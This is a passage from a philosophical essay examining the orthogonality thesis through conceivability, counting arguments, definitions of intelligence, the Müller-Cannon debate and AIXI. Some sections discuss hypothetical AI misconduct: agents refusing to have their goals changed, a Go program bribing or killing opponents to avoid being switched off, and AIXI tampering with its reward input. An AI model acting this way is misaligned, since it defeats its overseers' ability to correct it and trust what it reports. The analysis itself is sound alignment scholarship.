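The goal also needs more detail. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a critical comment on Arbital's article, wondered whether a paperclip maximiser might loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. The sand-counter would face similar questions, such as when a crumb of coral becomes a grain of sand. These questions seem answerable. Geologists define sand as particles between about a sixteenth of a millimetre and two millimetres across, and the agent could use that definition for ever without planning any worse.

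One can continue like this for a long time without finding a problem, which makes the sand-counter a better case than transparent iron. Whether something is iron depends on its atomic structure, so a description that omits the structure omits what makes it iron. Skill at planning depends on what an agent manages to do in many different situations, which people can describe in ordinary language. The sand-counter therefore seems positively conceivable, both at first glance and on a second look.

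Nobody reading Bostrom's sentence imagines the program. That may not matter if the question is only whether the pattern of behaviour is coherent. But if the question is whether a machine with finite memory and speed could produce the behaviour, leaving out the program is like leaving out the electrons when we imagine the lump of iron. Kant would have called this second question one about a thing's real possibility, which we cannot settle by showing that its concept is consistent. Chalmers himself thinks it very implausible that conceiving of something shows it to be physically possible.

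| | Negative: no contradiction found | Positive: an imagined situation makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| At first glance | The sand-counter meets this | It meets this for behaviour, with the mechanism left out |
| On ideal reflection | Not shown by imagining it | Not shown by imagining it |

However well people imagine, conceiving of the sand-counter is evidence about only one goal, and the thesis covers more or less all of them. One could repeat the exercise with paperclips and the digits of pi, but all three are simple goals chosen because they are easy to think about.

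### A formula that could not exist

Mathematicians have sometimes spent centuries looking for things that turned out to be impossible. For example, many people learn the quadratic formula at school, which solves any equation whose highest power is x² using only arithmetic and a square root. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found formulas for equations with x³ and x⁴, which also need cube roots. The obvious next step was a formula for equations with x⁵, and people looked for one for more than 250 years.

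As a schoolboy, the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel believed he had found a general formula for solving equations whose highest power is x⁵. A professor in Copenhagen asked him to try his method on a specific equation, and Abel discovered a mistake. In 1824 he proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve all such equations, although they do have solutions and some are easy to find.

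The formula was impossible even before 1824, while capable people were still looking for it. They could conceive of it in the negative sense, because nothing they knew ruled it out. They could even picture a colleague announcing it, as in van Inwagen's example of the Nobel ceremony. But none of them could imagine the formula itself, because no such formula exists.

Mathematicians' success with equations in x², x³ and x⁴ wrongly suggested that they would also succeed with x⁵. Similarly, being able to imagine agents that want sand, paperclips or the digits of pi is not enough to establish that an agent could have more or less any goal, because these may only be the easy cases. The comparison with equations gives no reason to think that the conclusion about goals is also false.

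It is also hard to judge by intuition the minimum resources a task requires, which matters for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The method taught in schools for multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n³ steps when each has n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen surprised people with a method that takes only about n^2.81. Any method needs at least about n² steps, because it has to write down the n² numbers in the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traced opinions about whether any method could reach that minimum to a feeling for how the world ought to be. The strong form is also a claim about minimum resources. It may well be true of paperclips and sand, but nobody can check it by imagining an agent that looks efficient.

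### The argument from the number of possible minds

Some defenders of the thesis argue that there are so many possible minds that, for almost any goal, at least one of them must have it. This argument does not rely on imagining any particular mind.

Arbital's article gives the argument in numbers. If a million bits, or yes-or-no choices, are enough to specify a mind, that is only about as much information as a small photograph holds, but it allows 2^1,000,000 different designs, a number with 301,030 digits. A single example would prove the claim that some mind has a property P and refute the claim that no mind has it, so the first claim has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true and the second has as many chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion choices.

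The reasoning would be very powerful if each design independently had a probability p of having the property. The probability that none has it would then be (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of designs. If N = 2^1,000,000 and p is only 1 in 2^999,990, the expected number of designs with the property is 1,024, and the probability that there are none is about e^−1024, which is practically zero.

However, designs differ from lottery tickets in that a single reason can rule them all out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an undiscovered theorem that no highly intelligent mind can have sand-counting as its only final goal. If the theorem holds, none of the 2^1,000,000 designs is such a mind. So the probability that there is no such mind is at least 10%, even if the number of bits rises to a billion. The number of designs matters only if one assumes that there is no general obstacle,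 and the two sides disagree about whether there is one.

Geraschenko made this point with an example from arithmetic. He compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations "because there are so many integers". There are infinitely many integers, more than 2^1,000,000, but none has two. For example, 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, and only the order can change. If a prime number divides a product, it must divide one of the numbers in the product. So given two factorisations of the same integer, any prime in the first must also appear in the second. Cancelling that prime from both and repeating the process shows that the two lists are the same. This proves the result for every integer without checking each one.

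A counting argument can prove that something exists, but it usually has to compare two numbers. In a room of 367 people, for example, at least two must share a birthday because there are only 366 possible birthdays. The argument about minds has only one number. Its defender would need a second premise about how goals are distributed among intelligent designs, and that premise, rather than the count, would support the conclusion.

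One might also doubt that the large number is the relevant one. The LessWrong essay *A rejection of the Orthogonality Thesis* questions whether there is reason to believe in a large space of minds, since in practice there is often a single underlying mechanism for how a thing works. A commenter replied that this has no bearing on the thesis, because an agent could have a goal even if there were only one effective way to work out how to achieve it. The reply is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't support the argument from numbers. Most strings of a million bits presumably describe nothing that can think. If all the strings that describe highly intelligent minds describe minds that work in much the same way, the size of the whole space is irrelevant, and the question is whether working that way restricts which goals a mind can have.

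### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

Another test is to substitute a different property in the argument and see whether the conclusion is acceptable. For example, one could argue that there are many possible minds, so some of them must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital's article includes this objection under the heading of arguments that prove too much.

The result is acceptable in one way, since some minds, including a few small children, surely do believe that 2 + 2 = 5. But nobody would accept that such a mind could be as intelligent as any other. One would expect it to be weak, to have further defects that keep it from correcting the mistake, or to need a more complicated design. Anyone who finds a final goal of making paperclips equally strange can say the same about a paperclip maximiser. Arbital's article therefore grants that, for a reader who does not already accept the thesis, the number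 of possible minds supports at most an "ultraweak" version of it, on which some possible mind wants paperclips, however weak or badly designed that mind is.

The example of the integers is more damaging because its conclusion is false. Together, the two examples show that the argument largely fails as a proof. The number of possible minds does not guarantee that any of them has a given property, and even if some do, it doesn't follow that they are intelligent.

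A second argument in the article does no better on the same test. The argument is that every judgement that curing cancer is preferable to making paperclips comes from some process inside a mind, and that a mind with a different process could judge the other way. Both points are true, but they are equally true of the judgement that 2 + 2 = 4.

Geraschenko had asked whether the size of the space also shows that there are powerful agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the article's editors, replied in the comments that one could argue this, and took it as a sign that the argument may be too crude to be more than an "intuition pump", a way of prompting people to see a question differently. He described it as the first of six successively stronger arguments, included because it pushes in the right direction and counteracts other careless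 intuitions, such as the idea that AIs are a strange new species and we need only find out what it wants. A claim about all AIs has many opportunities to be wrong, and people who start by asking what AIs want tend to forget this. But he said that the argument does not settle the question, and that anyone who thought it did would be proving much too much.

Someone who is confident that every AI will want to be left alone, only because it seems natural, should become less confident after thinking about how many kinds of AI there could be. But this gives them no information about whether all AIs might want this for a reason they haven't considered, so it has little force against a critic who suspects there is one.

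The later arguments hold up better when we replace paperclips with 2 + 2 = 5. One is that a paperclip maximiser would be no worse at science than anyone else, because it could see as well as we can that research would eventually lead to more paperclips. A mind that gets its sums wrong, however, would be at a disadvantage in designing a bridge. Another argument is that an agent would refuse to have its goals changed. Mahatma Gandhi would turn down a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee that people would die, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse to be made kind, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

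An intelligent mind that wants to achieve anything has a reason to check its beliefs against the evidence, so it would not protect a belief in the way it would protect a goal. A mind that believes the sky is green would regard the belief that the sky is blue as false. But it can look at the sky, and it will then change its mind. An agent that wants paperclips has no comparable reason to let an observation decide whether it should go on wanting them, because it would not expect more paperclips to result. This difference between goals and beliefs does not depend on the number of possible minds.

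It doesn't fully answer the critics either. Another comment on Arbital's article points out that an agent's wish to keep its goals does not show that it can become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. An agent with circular preferences might want to keep those too, and they could limit how capable it became. Geraschenko agreed that it is unreasonable to expect all AIs to end up with the same goal, but he denied that this is the only alternative to the thesis. He thought there are probably theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals in some way. He and Yudkowsky both regard the argument from numbers as an intuition pump. Their main disagreement is over whether anything further up Yudkowsky's list rules out such theorems. The strongest candidates there are explicit designs for agents that accept any goal.

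## Whether the thesis is true by the definition of intelligence

The quickest defence of the orthogonality thesis needs no imagined minds and no counting, only the meaning of a word. If "intelligence" is skill at reaching whatever goal one has, then independence from goals seems to be built in. Anyone who understands the word could know a priori that the thesis is true, much as they know that vixens are female. The argument has four steps:

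1. Intelligence is skill at reaching whatever final goal one has.
2. That definition mentions no particular goal.
3. So being highly intelligent places no restriction on an agent's final goal.
4. So more or less any final goal could belong to a highly intelligent agent.

The first step is a choice about how to use the word "intelligence", and the second is plainly true of the word used that way. But the third doesn't follow, because a definition can determine something it doesn't mention. Arnauld's student knew the definition of a right-angled triangle but had not yet learned that it fixes how the areas of the squares on the sides are related. The first two steps do show that no goal counts as unintelligent merely because of what the word means.

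The fourth step also needs agents that fit the definition, and no definition can supply them. Suppose we define a good runner as someone who is fast over whatever distance she has chosen. This definition is neutral between 100 metres and the marathon, but it does not settle whether a body built to win at one distance could win at the other, or whether anyone could run 500 kilometres without a rest. Similarly, under the definition of intelligence, a sand-counter would have to be very good at getting sand counted to qualify as intelligent. The definition does not settle whether an agent that wanted only that could be very good at it.

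Defenders of the thesis usually picture a single general ability that one can direct at any goal. In the comments on Arbital's article, Christiano doubted that such an ability has to exist. A large firm's accounts department does much the same work whether the firm makes toys or missiles, but a mind may have no equivalent part. Christiano suggested that, at some level of organisation, a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals, because one can't direct generic behaviour at an arbitrary goal afterwards. Systems with more complex goals would then have to do at least slightly more work. He offered this as a possibility, and the definition of intelligence doesn't exclude it. It threatens the strong form of the thesis more than the weak form.

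*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* accepts roughly the first step but rejects the conclusion. It defines intelligence as the knowledge, heuristics and reasoning abilities that an agent uses to achieve its goals, which is close to Bostrom's usage, but it denies that intelligence and values are separate. That denial may be wrong about artificial minds, but it isn't a misuse of the word "intelligence".

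The definition also fails when we compare agents. A thermostat set to 20 degrees nearly always achieves its goal, if it has one, while a medical researcher who wants to cure cancer may fail for a whole career. Yet nobody concludes that the thermostat is more intelligent. To avoid ranking the thermostat higher, most careful definitions require success at many tasks, not just the agent's own.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

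The best-known exact definition of this kind comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

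- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
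- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.
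- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game in which someone keeps tossing two coins, and the player wins both coins by correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins another guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice and switch. The formula adds up an agent's results over infinitely many games of this sort. Simpler games get more weight because Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

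The formula contains no symbol for a goal. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but decided that this would limit the agent to one goal. They also decided against telling the agent what to do, because that would require language, which even clever animals such as dogs mostly lack. Instead, they had the environment give reward, as an animal trainer does, and defined the agent's goal as getting as much reward as possible. They remark that this goal is fixed in a sense but flexible in a broader sense, because an environment can reward anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

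This measure works well for agents that want reward and badly for agents that want something else. In ordinary life, a paperclip maximiser would try hard to win the coin game, because it could use the money to buy wire for paperclips. But each environment in the sum is a complete world, and this one contains only coins and guesses, so the paperclip maximiser has no reason to guess well. A crude program that keeps a table of which guesses have been rewarded will outscore it. The same happens in every environment where reward has no connection with paperclips.

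A later extension of the measure makes the bias exact. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allowed rewards to run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image in which all rewards have the opposite sign. They proved that one can choose the reference computer so that an environment and its mirror image are always equally complex. An agent that ignores reward behaves the same way in both, so if it collects 0.3 in one, it collects −0.3 in the other. With that choice of computer, the two results have equal weight and cancel. This happens for every pair, so the agent's total is 0, however well it pursues other things. A sand-counter would therefore score 0 if it made no use of reward, even as a clue to where the sand is.

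Alexander and Hutter also considered an agent's "dual", which treats punishments the way the original agent treats rewards. The dual is as resourceful as the original but has the opposite goal, and its score is exactly the negative of the original's. The paper discusses using the absolute value of the score instead, which would give both agents the same score, but the sand-counter would still score 0.

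Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, and that they folded it into the environment for convenience. But using such a system to score each agent on its own goal would not repair the measure, because it brings back the problem of the thermostat. They describe an environment that gives maximal reward whatever the agent does, and an agent whose own goal is that easy to satisfy would get the maximum score for doing nothing. Bostrom's graph requires a single scale of intelligence on which agents with different goals can score equally, and it is not obvious how to construct one.

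The weights aren't neutral either. An environment includes its rule for giving reward, so success at simply described tasks counts for more than success at complicated ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Alexander and Hutter point out that one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a reference computer on which chess-related environments are easiest to program. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects their appeal to simplicity.

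The measure also cannot support the strong form of the thesis, which is about the resources an agent needs to pursue its goal, because Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore efficiency. On their definition, an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would be as intelligent as a clever algorithm that behaved the same way.

A defender of orthogonality can reply that the sand-counter has the ability to earn reward but doesn't use it, like a gifted pupil who refuses to sit an exam. This seems right, and it fits Bostrom's looser definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. But if an agent can have this capacity without using it to earn reward, the defender now has to show that an agent can have it whatever its final goal. Bostrom makes a claim of this sort when he remarks that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal, and no definition of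 planning would prove it.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The choice of definition also affects what people can do with the thesis, since they mostly use it as a premise in a longer argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
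3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but they object that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses. People who defend the first premise have in mind general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is invalid, so Müller and Cannon try each sense in both premises.

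Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals, and sometimes they revise them and act on the new ones. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain ought to be able to revise its goals in the same way, and Müller and Cannon conclude that the orthogonality thesis would then need substantial new arguments. If general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the thesis may still be true of that part, but this isn't enough for the argument, because the first premise is about general intelligence as a whole.

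Now suppose that both are about instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to consider its electricity supply, its opponent's psychology and the possibility that someone will switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to widen its view like a general has more than instrumental intelligence, and they see no reason why it should stop short of asking whether its own goal is worth pursuing.

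Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about such a program expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that bribing or killing its opponents would improve its chances. But they apparently don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

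They discuss two replies. One is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection cannot reveal a better one. The other is that a machine might see what is right and not be moved by it. They think anyone who gives either reply must argue for it explicitly. They also acknowledge that they could be wrong, and that there may be notions of intelligence between the two extremes.

The general is a weaker example than it looks. When she gives up a battle to win the war, she revises one goal to serve another that she keeps, which is instrumental reasoning on a large scale. The example would help Müller and Cannon's case only if she asked whether the war was worth winning and answered by some standard other than her own aims.

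### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes a similar point and concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon list four claims a defender might make about a superintelligent agent, and Häggström goes through each one.

- The agent is unable to reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition can do whatever people can do.
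- It is able to reflect on them but would not. He thinks it would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, and would sometimes reflect on its final goal, though how often is an open question that may depend on its design.
- It would reflect but never revise its final goal. He thinks this is nearly right.
- It would revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rejects this too, because in AI a system's goal just is what it acts to achieve.

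Häggström's case for the third answer is that comparing goals requires a standard, and a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead has only its current goal as a standard. So it normally keeps that goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. One exception is if a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser then rewrites itself because it works out that this gives more paperclips, so its reflection still serves the goal it is about to give up. Häggström says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and therefore proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental.

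His answer to the charge of arbitrariness depends on two senses of "accessible". A thought may be accessible to an agent in the sense that the agent can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the agent can come to believe it. A superintelligent Go player can certainly consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. Whether the player would come to believe this thought depends on whether the thought is true, since more intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and the program is intelligent enough to reject it. If the phrase means more suffering and less pleasure in the world, the program can agree that the thought is true and carry on as before, since it was never trying to reduce suffering.

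This could fail if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and if knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but grants that if it were true it would defeat most of his reasoning. He still thinks the argument for existential risk survives, because anyone who is unsure about the Tall Order should lower their estimate of the danger, but not to zero. Following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, he also mentions an intermediate possibility, in which the goals of superintelligent agents settle at one of a limited number of stable points.

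In the reply, Häggström discusses a question from the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström had answered that an AI that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is another argument from definition, but it depends on the definition of "goal" instead of "intelligence". If we say that every agent that abandons a final goal had a different one all along, then no observation could show an intelligent agent giving up its final goal. But it would also be unclear whether any intelligent agent had paperclips as its final goal. Häggström admits that his answer assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending, and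 that it therefore has "a bit of circularity to it".

His reply does show that being able to examine a goal does not guarantee that an agent will drop it, so Müller and Cannon need an extra premise about what reflection leads to. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, takes the same side. He reads the orthogonality thesis as claiming only that a superintelligence might not care about the answers to moral questions, even if it were the best of all at moral reasoning and wrote excellent papers on ethics. To the objection that people do revise their final goals, Dung replies that human final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning, or that humans and AI systems may just differ in this respect. The first suggestion seems strained, since hunger strikers refuse food and many people would say that their deepest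 aims have little to do with such drives. The second is more plausible, but it is a claim about how particular systems work.

### Thick definitions

Critics of the thesis can also appeal to definitions. Some philosophers prefer what Bostrom calls a "normatively thicker" concept, on which a fully rational or intelligent agent must also have reasonable aims. The usual test case is Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't mind any agony that will fall on a future Tuesday. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that restricting intelligence to instrumental rationality is a choice that reflects values, and that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. It recommends imagining agents that can dissent about final goals, and warns that the narrower view prepares the way for agents that cannot question what their designers want. This may be very sensible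 advice about what to build, but it is not an objection to the orthogonality thesis, because the warning presupposes that people could build capable agents that don't question their goals.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the narrow meaning of "intelligence", which is optimising within a given goal, and uses "wisdom" for judging whether the goal deserves to be optimised. Part of the paper's case for treating the two as different properties is that orthogonality would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. That argument assumes orthogonality, so it would be circular to cite the distinction as evidence for orthogonality.

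Arbital argues that a thick definition of intelligence can exclude paperclip maximisers but doesn't make them less powerful. If an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that surround a star to capture its energy, then for practical purposes it doesn't matter whether anyone calls the agent intelligent or its aims reasonable. The article leaves critics room to claim that a paperclip maximiser must have some defect that would make it worse at science or engineering. That would be a substantive disagreement, because the claim implies a difference in what the agent can do.

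The article applies the same rule to its own side, describing the thesis as "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition". The strong form says that an agent with a goal need face no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. A defender could make this trivially true by counting every obstacle as part of that difficulty, so the article counts only the problem of finding actions that lead to, say, more paperclips. It would count against the thesis if a paperclip maximiser had special trouble making sure that it would go on wanting paperclips and an agent devoted to the good of all sapient life did not. In the comments, Geraschenko noticed another way to make the thesis trivial. If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology and leaves open which goals those are.

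A thick definition can make it true a priori that every superintelligence has good aims. But engineers who had built a machine better than any person at science, strategy and persuasion would then have to find out what it wanted before they knew whether it was a superintelligence, and its aims are what they had hoped to learn from the definition. A thin definition lets a defender dismiss the complaint that an agent devoted only to paperclips wouldn't deserve to be called intelligent, but it doesn't supply an example of an agent that wants paperclips and is good at getting them. Dung sets a test for critics that doesn't depend on either definition. They would have to show that an agent cannot possess or acquire some of the abilities it needs for solving problems unless it has particular final goals. A defender who wants to prove the opposite has to describe an agent with those abilities without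 specifying its goal.

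## Proving the thesis by describing an agent

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can try to meet Frege's demand for an actual example by describing how an agent works in enough detail for anyone to check that it plans well and has the goal in question. This is stronger than finding no contradiction in the idea of a sand-counter, because it produces the thing whose possibility was in doubt. If the description uses only ordinary mathematics, it contains a contradiction only if ordinary mathematics does.

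A single description can also cover many goals. Suppose an agent's design leaves the goal unspecified, and the rest of the design works whatever goal is supplied. Then we don't need to imagine separate agents with goals involving paperclips, sand and the digits of pi, or worry that these were only the easy cases.

### A planner with a replaceable goal

Imagine a machine with a day's supply of steel and three ways to use it. It could run an old paperclip press, which will make 1,000 paperclips unless it breaks. It could repair a village pump, which will give 500 people clean water if the repair works. Or it could trade the steel to a neighbour for 400 paperclips and enough water filters for 200 people.

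The machine has three parts. Its world model gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Its utility function gives each outcome a number. For each action, its search procedure multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

| Action | What the world model predicts | Expected utility if it counts paperclips | Expected utility if it counts people with clean water |
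|---|---|---|---|
| Run the press | 90%: 1,000 paperclips; 10%: nothing | 900 | 0 |
| Repair the pump | 80%: water for 500 people; 20%: nothing | 0 | 400 |
| Trade the steel | Certain: 400 paperclips and water for 200 people | 400 | 200 |

The machine runs the press under the first utility function and repairs the pump under the second. Swapping the functions doesn't change its predictions or search procedure. A third function could count each paperclip as a loss. A machine with that function would also repair the pump, because the other two actions produce paperclips, and the villagers might well mistake it for a kind machine.

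In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong says the thesis would be trivially true of an AI built this way, since its designers could substitute any utility function they liked. He adds that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace, and neither do humans. This isn't a problem for the weak form, which needs only one suitable design for each goal. But the machine with the press isn't highly intelligent, because somebody else gave it the probabilities and it has only three actions to compare.

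The separation is harder to maintain when the machine has to gather its own information and can't gather all of it. Suppose it has time for only one inspection before it acts. Inspecting the press would show whether it is going to break, and inspecting the pump would show whether the repair will work.

If the machine's goal is to get paperclips, inspecting the press raises its average from 900 to 940. Nine times in ten it goes on to make 1,000, and the tenth time it trades the steel for 400 instead of wasting the day. Inspecting the pump gains it nothing. If its goal is for people to have clean water, inspecting the pump raises the average from 400 people to 440, and inspecting the press gains it nothing. Swapping the goal therefore changes what the machine should inspect and what it will end up knowing, so the goal affects the part that makes predictions.

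Arbital's article argues that an agent can settle factual questions without ranking anything as better or worse, as a person can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether to go outside. But it grants that an efficient agent must choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing time on, and that this choice seems to need a ranking. It answers that very different goals often call for the same investigations. For example, both versions of the machine would benefit from learning how metal wears out.

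A defender can correctly add that one rule, "make whichever inspection most improves the expected result", serves both goals equally well. But applying the rule also takes time, and a machine that worked out the value of every possible inspection would never get to the press. A planner with limited time needs shortcuts about what to notice, and shortcuts that suit paperclips may not suit pumps. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that complete separation is too inefficient to be the normal case. A planner with unlimited time can predict everything and needs no shortcuts, which is why the formal proofs begin with agents that have no such limits.

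### The AIXI formula

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It knows nothing about its environment at first, and it learns by acting and seeing what happens. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its simplest version in one line:

aₖ := arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), where the last sum runs over every program q such that U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

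- k is the present cycle and m is the last one in the agent's life. In each cycle the agent acts once and the environment responds once.
- aₖ is the agent's action in cycle k. The environment answers with an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number.
- q is a program, and each program is a hypothesis about how the environment works.
- U is a fixed reference computer. It runs q on the agent's actions and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far count.
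- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) gives short programs more weight than long ones.
- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end.
- The max and Σ signs alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. Each Σ adds up over the environment's possible responses, and each max picks the best action given what has happened by then.
- "arg max" means that the formula returns the best action itself, not the reward it leads to.

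Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, can press a left or a right button, and has only two programs that fit the past. A 5-bit program predicts that the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. An 8-bit program predicts the reverse. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so pressing left scores 1/32, pressing right scores 1/256, and AIXI presses left. If the left button had already failed to give a reward in an earlier cycle, the 5-bit program would have been eliminated and AIXI would press right. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

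*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when one averages over all computable environments using AIXI's weights. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is an average of this kind, so AIXI scores highest on it by definition. AIXI still doesn't get the highest possible reward in every environment, and no agent could, because some environments reward exactly what others punish.

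The total in square brackets is the only part of the formula that specifies a goal. *Universal agents and utility functions*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes replacing that total with a utility function that assigns a number to every possible history of actions and observations. The programs then need to print only observations, and changing the utility function doesn't change the programs or their weights, just as it didn't change the predictions in the example of the press and the pump.

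Whether a best agent still exists after the swap is a mathematical question. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that one does for every continuous utility function, which roughly means one where events in the distant future make only a small difference to the total. To show why some condition like this is needed, they describe a button that gives a reward only once. An agent that first presses it at step t gets 1 − 1/t, so waiting until step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best for this goal. The thesis still holds in this example because it requires only a highly intelligent agent, and an agent that presses at step 1,000,000 does very well.

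This theorem is probably the closest the thesis has to a proof. It is a priori, covers an infinite range of goals, and uses "intelligence" in the ordinary instrumental sense, since the agent predicts, plans and chooses. Frege could not object that the words have lost their meanings, as he might when the number 17 counts as omnipotent.

### No computer can run it

AIXI considers all of the infinitely many programs that fit its history. Hutter calls it "only limit-computable", which means a computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right answer, but in general it couldn't tell when this had happened. He also describes AIXItl, a version with limits on computing time and program length. A computer could run AIXItl in principle, but it would take far too long to be useful.

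A much rougher approximation does run on a real computer. Hutter reports that the same program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. So a physical machine can pursue different rewards with the same learning method, at least in simple games.

The formula also places the agent outside its world. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier between the two that only observations and actions can cross, whereas a real agent is part of the world it is trying to learn about. A computer that considers every possible world in full can't fit inside one of them. AIXI therefore bears on logical possibility, and a claim about physical possibility would need another argument.

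### Rewards and paperclips

AIXI's goal also differs from the goals people usually have in mind. In 2012 Armstrong posted a draft of his paper, *General purpose intelligence*, on LessWrong, in which he wrote that AIXI and its variants work for any utility function one plugs into them. A commenter answered that this was false, because AIXI "can maximize only a sensory reward channel". Armstrong thanked the commenter and said he would see what he could rescue. In the published paper, he claims less. He calls AIXI the best agent among those that maximise a reward signal and says that one can pair any measurable goal with such a signal. In a footnote, he sets aside the problem of how to measure a goal.

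That problem is serious. Suppose someone gives AIXI a reward for every grain of sand that a camera records. If AIXI can get at the camera, its best plan may be to show it an endless film of sand. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, another LessWrong essay, also predicts that, given the chance, the agent would tamper with its input to observe good things instead of making them happen. Such an agent may be highly intelligent, but it wants a high number on its input channel, and it would count sand only as long as nothing easier produced that number.

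Replacing the reward with a utility function over histories only partly solves the problem. A history is a list of actions and observations. If real sand and a perfect film of sand lead to the same list, the function must give them the same value. Designers could give a low value to histories in which the agent interferes with the camera, but they would have to recognise every form of interference from the list alone.

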